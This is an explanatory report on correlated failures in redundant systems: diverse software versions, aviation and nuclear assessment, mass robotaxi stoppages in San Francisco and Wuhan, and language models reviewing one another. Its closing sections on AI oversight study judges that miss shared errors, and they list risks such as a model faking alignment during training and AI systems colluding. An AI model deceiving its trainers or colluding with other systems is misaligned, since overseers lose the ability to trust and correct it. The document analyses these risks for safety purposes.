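Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs written independently can still fail together. Some inputs are harder for every programmer to handle correctly, so the programs are more likely to fail on the same ones.

Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on that particular input is θ(x) × θ(x). The inputs vary, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across all the inputs the system will meet. By the definition of variance,

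P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The independence assumption keeps only the squared average and leaves out the variance. This is correct if every input is equally difficult, because the variance is then zero. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities would suggest.

Suppose that 1% of inputs defeat a version with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.0001. The average failure probability is

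0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

and its square is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability of a joint failure is

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴,

about 83 times higher. If one version has just failed, there is a 91% chance that the input was one of the hard ones, and so the other version has about a 9% chance of failing on it.

| Two channels | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Same program in both | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
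| Separately written programs | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent failures | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

When both channels run the same program, as on Ariane 5, the second channel adds no protection against a software error. In this example, using a separately written program in the second channel makes joint failure 11 times rarer, which may be worth the cost, but joint failure would be about 900 times rarer if the two programs failed independently.

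Eckhardt and Lee work through a similar example with majority voting. An average version fails on one input in 5,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. Five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee's model requires 17. They chose these difficulty levels as a plausible illustration because they had almost no data on real programs.

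They also found that adding versions can make the system less reliable. If more than half of all programmers would write a version that fails on a given input, a larger set of versions is more likely to outvote the correct answer. When there are a few such inputs, adding versions at first lowers the probability of failure and later raises it.

The formula describes the average over many pairs of programmers. The programs written by a particular pair may do much better than this average, or even have no failing inputs in common, but the buyer of two new programs does not know in advance whether they will.

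### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions deliberately written using different methods. They describe a method as a series of decisions, and show that different decisions are likely to produce programs that fail in different ways. Inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for another. The variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the difficulties of an input for the two methods, which can be negative, as in the model Littlewood later applied to hardware.

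Suppose that version A has the failure probabilities in the example above, and that a different method gives version B a separate 1% of hard inputs. The chance that both fail falls to

2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001² ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷,

about a sixth of the independent figure. This advantage is fragile. It disappears if just 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, and if 10% of them are, the pair fails together about eight times as often as independence predicts. To claim the benefit, an engineer would have to know almost exactly which inputs are hard for each method.

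For systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller derive the best way to divide the available methods between the versions. For two-out-of-three voting, they find no equally simple rule without assumptions that nobody can verify in practice.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write programs. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to generate 69 versions from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 ran without failure on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

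Many of the programs made the same mistake. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The faulty ones calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger, so these programs wrongly determined that the points did not fit.

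Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. In more than half of the mixed-language pairs where both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The geometry was the same despite the different languages and tools, and Ron and colleagues conclude that these variations do not amount to different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

The researchers still consider majority voting useful. Failures averaged 387 per million for single versions and 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one very poor version caused more than half of the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it does not help when two of the three make the same mistake.

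### Why certification gives software no failure probability

Aircraft makers deal with software errors separately from hardware failures. They give each item of software a development assurance level, from A to E, according to how serious an error's consequences could be. DO-178C, the industry's main standard for aircraft software, lists what developers must do at each level. At level A, where an error could be catastrophic, they must trace the requirements to the code and its tests, and show that the tests exercised every condition in every decision. The FAA accepts development assurance as part of the case that a system is safe.

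The level assigned to a program describes how carefully people developed and checked it. Analysts do not convert that level into a failure rate, so the quantified fault tree for a flight-control computer normally includes failures of the electronics but no number for an error in the program.

There are good reasons for this. A program does not wear out, and it fails every time the same input arrives in the same state. Its failure rate depends on how often the aircraft meets a triggering input, which is hard to estimate because the developers would already have corrected the error if they knew what that input was. A rate measured in one kind of use may also be wrong for another. The Ariane error, for example, had a failure rate of zero on Ariane 4 and one per flight on Ariane 5.

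Measuring a sufficiently low failure rate is also impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software, whether it has one version or several. Testing two versions separately and multiplying their failure probabilities would take far fewer hours, but this assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli say no experiment can establish that at such low failure rates.

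A made-up number could also do harm. If an analyst entered 10⁻¹⁰ for software errors because the software had a level A certificate, the fault tree would look complete and reviewers might stop asking about the software.

The main objection is that leaving software errors out of the sum has the same effect as setting their probability to zero. The total then covers only hardware, yet engineers compare it with a limit for the whole system. In the FAA's worked example, the total is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the limit is 10⁻⁹. If that system included software, software errors could add only about 10⁻¹⁰ before the system exceeded the limit. By the rule of three, showing by test that they add no more than that would take 30 billion hours without a failure. Nobody has such evidence, and the development assurance level does not provide it.

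Without a term for shared software errors, the fault tree also gives the same reliability estimate for two computers running the same program as for two running different programs, if their electronics are equally reliable. The estimate therefore omits the benefit of using a different program on the second computer, which Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests could prevent most software failures.

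Another weakness of development assurance is that much of the work checks a program only against its requirements. The company that supplied Ariane's inertial units followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down. More thorough testing against that specification would have confirmed that the units met it. Aviation has separate procedures for checking the requirements of the whole system, and checks of that kind mattered most on Ariane.

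The aviation practice is defensible because it avoids inventing data. The result would be more informative if analysts labelled it as a hardware figure and listed shared software errors beside it as an unquantified cause of failure.

### Beta factors for nuclear software

Nuclear analysts have been more willing to quantify shared software errors. Plants are replacing analogue control equipment with digital systems, and redundant channels often run the same program. In 1997, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded research on the difficulties of this change, and common-cause failure remains one of them.

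Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, propose a way to estimate these failures with very little operating data. They attribute a software failure to a hidden defect and a trigger, the operating conditions that activate the defect. Channels with the same program share the defect but do not always meet the same trigger. For instance, if half the channels are down for maintenance, the trigger may reach only the others.

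The method therefore allows one channel to belong to several groups, each with its own β. The shared failure probability for a group is its β times the channel's total software failure probability, and whatever remains after subtracting all the groups is independent. Suppose that three channels run the same program, that two of them also read the same sensors, and that the system needs any two channels to work. Let each channel have a software failure probability of 10⁻⁴ when needed, with a β of 0.5 for the common program and 0.3 for the common sensors. The system then fails with probability

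0.5 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ = 8 × 10⁻⁵,

plus a negligible independent part. Treating all three channels as independent would have given 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is lower by a factor of more than 2,000.

To choose each β, analysts grade the system on eight subjects, including diversity, testing, safety culture and how well people understand the design, then add up the points and divide by a constant. Shorthill and colleagues adapted this method from Humphreys' checklist for hardware. For software, they raised the upper limit on β from 30% to 99.9% and gave more weight to diversity, because they expected identical programs to fail together more often than separately.

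An older checklist multiplies 19 scores instead of adding them, so a single good score can dominate the result. A system that has almost no protection from 18 of the defences (a score of 0.99 on each) but scores 0.1 on the last gets a β of 8%.

The new method can produce β values for different groups that add up to more than 1, in which case the analyst has to scale them down. Its weights and grades also rest on expert judgement, and the estimated shared failure probability can vary a thousandfold over the full range of β.

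Test records supply the total failure rate that β multiplies for diesel generators, but that total is uncertain for new software. The method can still help a designer compare one program in every channel with two programs, or common sensors with separate ones. The unknown total matters less in these comparisons if it is similar for both designs. The method gives much weaker support to a claim that either design meets an absolute limit.

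## A driverless taxi fleet stopped by one power cut

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet run copies of the same program, so one unusual event can make many of them stop together. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to traffic lights across the city. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some blocked firefighters, an ambulance and public transport.

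A city can cope with one stopped taxi, much as an airliner can cope with one failed generator, so the top event here is many cars stopped at the same time.

### The afternoon of 20 December

The power cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the service, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The company detected the first dark traffic lights at about noon, and its cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote help rose far above normal and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

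The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The stops averaged about two per car, and SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis counts stops, not cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The total also does not show how many cars were stopped at any one moment.

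SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes these records miss many cases, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

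The two accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours, but the firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Both accounts may be right, since one car in the way doesn't prove that the whole fleet was already in difficulty.

### Seventy people for the whole fleet

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the software has low confidence, the car requests confirmation from a remote employee that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. There was less than one manual retrieval for every 100 crossings, but a success rate of about 99% per junction was still too low to keep the streets clear.

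Waymo's entire global fleet shares about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, the company told a city hearing in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the power cut, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or roughly one employee on duty for every 36 cars.

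A simple model shows how a team of this size can seem more than large enough. The model uses 2,500 cars, 829 of them in the affected area, and a staff of 70. The other numbers are invented. Suppose each car normally needs help for one minute in every 100. On average, 25 cars then need help at once. If their needs are independent, the chance that more than 70 need it at a given moment is less than one in a trillion.

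Now suppose the power cut makes each of the 829 cars need a minute of help in every ten. Handling the requests would then take about 100 people, and a queue forms. The queue levels off at about 370 cars, each waiting a little over five minutes, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If all cities share one queue, more than 80 of those cars are in places where the traffic lights still work.

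The dependence can be drawn as a small tree:

```
Many cars block traffic at once
└─ AND
   ├─ Many cars ask for confirmation together
   │  └─ POWER CUT darkens lights across the city
   ├─ Remote staff cannot answer promptly
   │  └─ POWER CUT causes more requests than they can handle
   └─ Each car waits in the road for its answer
      └─ All the cars run the same program
```

The same power cut is at the bottom of the first two branches, and the third condition always holds. A large enough power cut is therefore enough by itself to cause the top event, as was a failure of the fan that cooled both power supplies. Waymo says that asking for confirmation had worked well in smaller power cuts.

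The fault tree contains both a common-cause failure and a cascade. The dark traffic lights affected many cars directly. Each unanswered request then lengthened the wait for the next car, and stopped cars added to the congestion around them.

Remote help can also fail when cars lose their network connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, and CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Since an unusual number of requests got through, many of the cars must still have been online. A wider network failure would be worse, because no number of remote staff could help cars without a connection.

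Waymo's hotline for first responders had already proved inadequate in another emergency, on 8 June 2025, when San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. On 20 December they made 31 calls, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline and the confirmation service are separate, but both were short of capacity. In fault-tree terms the shortage was dormant, because ordinary days did not reveal it.

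### Why a rate per mile does not measure this risk

Imagine a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which is stalled 0.1% of the time. If the cars stall independently, one is stalled on average, and the probability that 50 or more are stalled at a given moment is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Now add a shared trigger that stalls half the fleet for two hours once a year. This raises each car's average stalled time by

0.5 × 2 / 8,760 ≈ 0.011%.

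| | Independent stalls only | With the yearly trigger | With the trigger, and half the independent stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time an average car is stalled | 0.100% | 0.111% | 0.061% |
| Average number of cars stalled | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 50 or more stalled at once | Practically never | Once a year | Once a year |

The trigger hardly changes the average, so the fleet in the last column looks the most reliable of the three even though 500 of its cars still stop together every year. A rate of stalls per mile has the same defect, because it counts 500 stalls on one evening the same as 500 spread over a year, although the two are very different for an ambulance crew.

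Counting miles also overstates the evidence. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of driverless operation, but a power cut can affect all the cars in a city at once. A thousand cars operating there for a year therefore provide only one year of evidence about citywide triggers. By the rule of three, the fleet would need three years without a mass stoppage to show that the rate is below one a year, however many miles it had driven.

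### What Waymo's crash figure establishes

The Voice of San Francisco quotes Michael Magee, Waymo's government relations director for California, as saying at the March hearing that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. If the comparison is sound, the cars have 12 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. That is a large reduction in the most serious harm, and a rate is a sensible way to measure it because most crashes involve one car at a time.

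Readers can't tell from the percentage how many crashes it is based on, or whether the human drivers used similar streets at similar hours. Suppose human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had six. The reduction would be 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 96%, even if the figure for human drivers were exact. With fewer crashes, the interval would be wider.

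The 88% figure covers only crashes, so it doesn't count a taxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes or any resulting harm to the patient. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found both reduced crash risk and disrupted emergency services. The power cut is therefore not evidence against the 88%. Waymo's filing gives no probability of a mass stoppage, so the power cut did not disprove a published estimate of that either.

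Some shared faults do show up in a crash rate. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The cars share the program's errors, but they meet school buses at different times and places, so the number of violations grows with the miles driven and a rate can reveal them. A power cut, by contrast, triggers the shared behaviour in hundreds of cars within an hour.

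Software updates are another shared cause of failure. Waymo can correct an error across the fleet much faster than a garage could repair thousands of cars, but a faulty update could spread just as quickly. The fleet's earlier crash record would provide little evidence about the new version. Trying each update on a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage if those cars met the conditions that trigger the fault.

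### Fewer questions at dark junctions

Waymo made two changes that address the queue directly. Staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo product director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

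This is a better remedy than hiring more people, since it removes much of the demand the power cut creates. But it also removes a check on the car's decisions. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a person had approved some of the 7,000 crossings in December, so they don't show how well the cars would have done alone. If the software handles a certain kind of dark junction wrongly, every car may make the same mistake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He may be right, but Waymo would have to compare crossings with and without confirmation to show it.

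A fault in the region marker could stay dormant until the next large power cut unless the company holds regular drills. The marker also has to reach the cars, which may be impossible if the mobile network is down, so the cars need a safe response that doesn't depend on a connection.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Waymo told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

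State regulators at the CPUC also asked Waymo for more information about procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions, which Waymo submitted in May (CPUC, 2026).

### Wuhan and the later stoppages of 2026

On 31 March 2026 at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that passengers got out safely and nobody was injured, although local media said some had been stuck for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so the known stoppages involved up to a tenth of it. It is not plausible that so many cars broke down independently in one evening.

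Police announced a "system failure" while they were still investigating the cause. A later commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. On this account, the program responded by stopping each car where it was, and several vehicles ran into stopped taxis from behind. Stopping may be the safest response for one car in trouble on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars do it on main roads. The risk assessment for a single car would not show this difference.

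The commentary also describes a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, that would require a car to control itself sensibly with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. That requirement would remove the branch of the fault tree that the Wuhan cars shared. Apollo Go's service in the city was still suspended in early July. Later that month, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had started to authorise driverless taxis again.

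Dozens of Waymo's cars also got stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July that year, and some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The shared cause affected only the cars in one part of the city.

In November a state order required Waymo to take its cars off California's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Regulators can take one human driver off the road without affecting the others, but an order prompted by concern about a program that all the cars run has to cover the whole fleet.

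The next day, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Taking cars off the road early limits how many a shared cause can affect, but it requires advance warning, which is usually available for storms but wasn't for the substation fire.

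## Language models that check one another's work

Developers often have a second language model review the first one's answers. A language model is an AI system, like those behind chatbots, trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A mistake reaches the user only if the first model makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the two errors go under an AND gate in a fault tree.

Suppose the first model gets 5% of questions wrong, and the reviewer is wrong about 5% of the answers it checks. If the errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions will have an undetected error. If the reviewer instead approves 30% of the first model's wrong answers, the figure is 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%, six times as high. In the beta-factor model, β for this pair would be 30%, compared with less than 2% for a pair of diesel generators failing to start.

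Reviewers with the same overall error rate can miss different numbers of wrong answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer that approves 15 of them and rejects 35 correct answers makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer that approves everything also makes 50 mistakes but catches none of the wrong answers. A reviewer with 95% accuracy can therefore leave undetected errors in anywhere from zero to 5% of all answers.

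A reviewer model that approves everything has a dormant failure, which goes unnoticed because most answers deserve approval. To detect it, developers have to give the reviewer answers they already know are wrong. If the reviewer catches all of 300 wrong answers, the rule of three gives developers about 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. A model that errs 5% of the time has to answer about 6,000 questions to produce 300 wrong answers, and someone has to identify them without the reviewer's help.

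### One pair of models, several percentages

Researchers usually compare models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but they divide by different totals when calculating how often models make the same mistakes. For example, two models might answer the same 1,000 questions and each get 50 wrong. Both are wrong on 25 of the questions, and on 15 of those they choose the same wrong option. If the second model reviews the first by answering each question itself and flagging any answers that differ, it misses only those 15 errors.

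| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, given that both are wrong | 15 / 25 | 60% |
| Second model wrong, given that the first is wrong | 25 / 50 | 50% |
| Same wrong answer, given that the first is wrong | 15 / 50 | 30% |
| Same wrong answer, given that at least one is wrong | 15 / 75 | 20% |
| Same wrong answer, out of all questions | 15 / 1,000 | 1.5% |

The 30% miss rate in the opening example corresponds to the third row. The best-known published percentages correspond to the first row and can't be used as miss rates. If the two models were both wrong on only five questions and chose the same option on three of them, the first row would still be 60%, but the third would be 6%.

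### How often the wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures, for each pair of models, how often their answers matched when both were wrong. It uses the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. These averages don't measure how likely the second model is to err when the first does.

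Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter one by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. (Its measure is in the fourth row of the table.) According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), shared difficulty alone can make two models agree more often than their accuracies imply, as it made separately written programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

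This matters more to someone who wants to know why models fail together than to someone who relies on the reviewer, because a question that both models get wrong leads to an undetected error whatever the reason.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and compared the results with human ratings of 450 of those pairings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings themselves, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

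### Higher scores for similar models

Many researchers now use language models as judges of other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

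In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had 39 language models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test in 14 subjects, both in free text and as multiple choice. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

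Their measure of similarity, CAPA, has the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA compares two models' observed agreement with chance agreement. Observed agreement is how often they choose the same option, whether right or wrong. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so if they spread their wrong answers evenly. CAPA is 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement and 1 when the models always agree. The two models in the table above agree on 940 questions, and chance would give about 903 if each question had four options, so their CAPA is 0.38. The full version uses the probability a model assigns to each option. CAPA measures how similar the models' answers are, not the probability that one model misses another's error.

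The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

One of their examples gives a rough idea of how often a judge misses errors. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family, which had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions. If the smaller model did no better without options to choose from, the judge approved at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, or about half. It also approved 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an unrelated model that scored 51%, so by the same reasoning it missed at least about a third of that model's errors. These were hard questions,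 and a judge might do much better on easier ones.

In a separate comparison, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

### Shared data, shared developers and similar accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the characteristics of a pair of models relate to matching errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which wrong answers matched, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 5 points. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while high accuracy in both models added 13.5.

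These are associations, and accuracy itself seems an unlikely cause. Accurate models may have something else in common, such as training data, that explains the similarity. Or they may get only the trickiest questions wrong, where one wrong option is nearly right. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main explanation in their data. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and switching architectures seemed unlikely to remove it. Goel and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary. To establish causation, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

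Shared training data is the most popular explanation for why models give the same wrong answers, because developers draw heavily on the same public internet. *Preference Leakage* (2025) comes closest to testing this experimentally, using models trained on text that another model had generated. Judges favoured the trained models when the judge was the generating model, a direct relative of it or a member of the same family. This is good evidence that shared data can bias a judge, but the experiments measured preferences and did not test whether shared data causes two models to make the same errors.

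Other explanations remain untested. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that more capable models behave more alike in a financial task, but leaves the reason to future work.

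### Measurements with newer models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven companies as judges. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. On 1,000 items, the judges were wrong 32% of the time on average, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

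This correlation leads to the quantity that matters for a reviewer. If two models have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation φ, then

P(second errs | first errs) = p + φ(1 − p).

With Kohli's averages, the probability that a second model errs when the first has erred is 0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68, or about 59%, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. If the same correlation held for models that err on only 5% of cases, the probability would be 42%, more than eight times the independent figure of 5%. However, the correlation may be different on easier tasks.

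All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 319 items where they all agreed. On the other 22 of the 51 items, they gave differing wrong answers, so a person who looked into the disagreement could have caught the error. The labels come from the human majority, which is not always right, and a doubtful label would make good judges appear to fail together.

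Kohli also converts the correlation into the number of independent votes the judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. For these nine, it comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or 2.6. Ten people would be worth between four and six votes by this measure, so people share errors too, but less often.

Other papers find similar losses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges are equivalent to between 2.9 and 3.5 independent ones, depending on the dataset. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*,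 2026). That percentage, like the 60% on Helm, applies only to wrong answers.

The widest test, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), compared 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together, so a developer using many models as reviewers should count joint failures directly.

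If all the models are wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, as Chen found, no voting scheme or other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 94.8% of the time. The figure is uncertain because it depends on 17 problems. Mistakes in the answer key or the scoring could also have affected it, and Chen had to re-mark the answers after an earlier scoring program misread some of the longer ones.

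### Several safety techniques applied to one model

Developers also apply several alignment techniques (methods of making an AI system behave as people intend) to the same model, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether these techniques are likely to fail in the same circumstances.

They argue that developers need several layers of protection because no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the techniques always fail together. The risk therefore depends on how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap.

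To find out, Dung and Mai list seven conditions that could undermine a technique:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers don't use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in a sudden jump.
- A model starts pretending to share human goals early in its training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes harmful behaviour in many other areas.
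- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- What a model learns in safety training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

They then decide which conditions apply to each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training reinforces those they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
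| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
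| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques need comparatively few resources and fit the way developers already train models, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. All the techniques except Scientist AI are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the first three alone is highly risky, and that research should favour techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if each is less reliable. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses.

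The entries in the table are judgements based on how each technique works and on earlier research, and experts could reasonably disagree about them. Dung and Mai did not test the techniques together, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some of the entries are inconsistent with their discussion. In the table, they mark representation engineering as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, but in the discussion they list deception as its only weakness. They mark iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but write that it may be prone to both.

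Even a correct table would not give the probability of joint failure. Suppose a dangerous condition arises with probability 10%. Each of three techniques fails 50% of the time when the condition is present and 1% of the time when it is absent, independently of the others in each case. One technique alone then fails with probability 5.9%. Cubing this gives 0.02%, but the true probability that all three fail is 1.25%, about 60 times higher. Although the techniques share a weakness, adding the second and third still reduces the risk by almost a factor of five.

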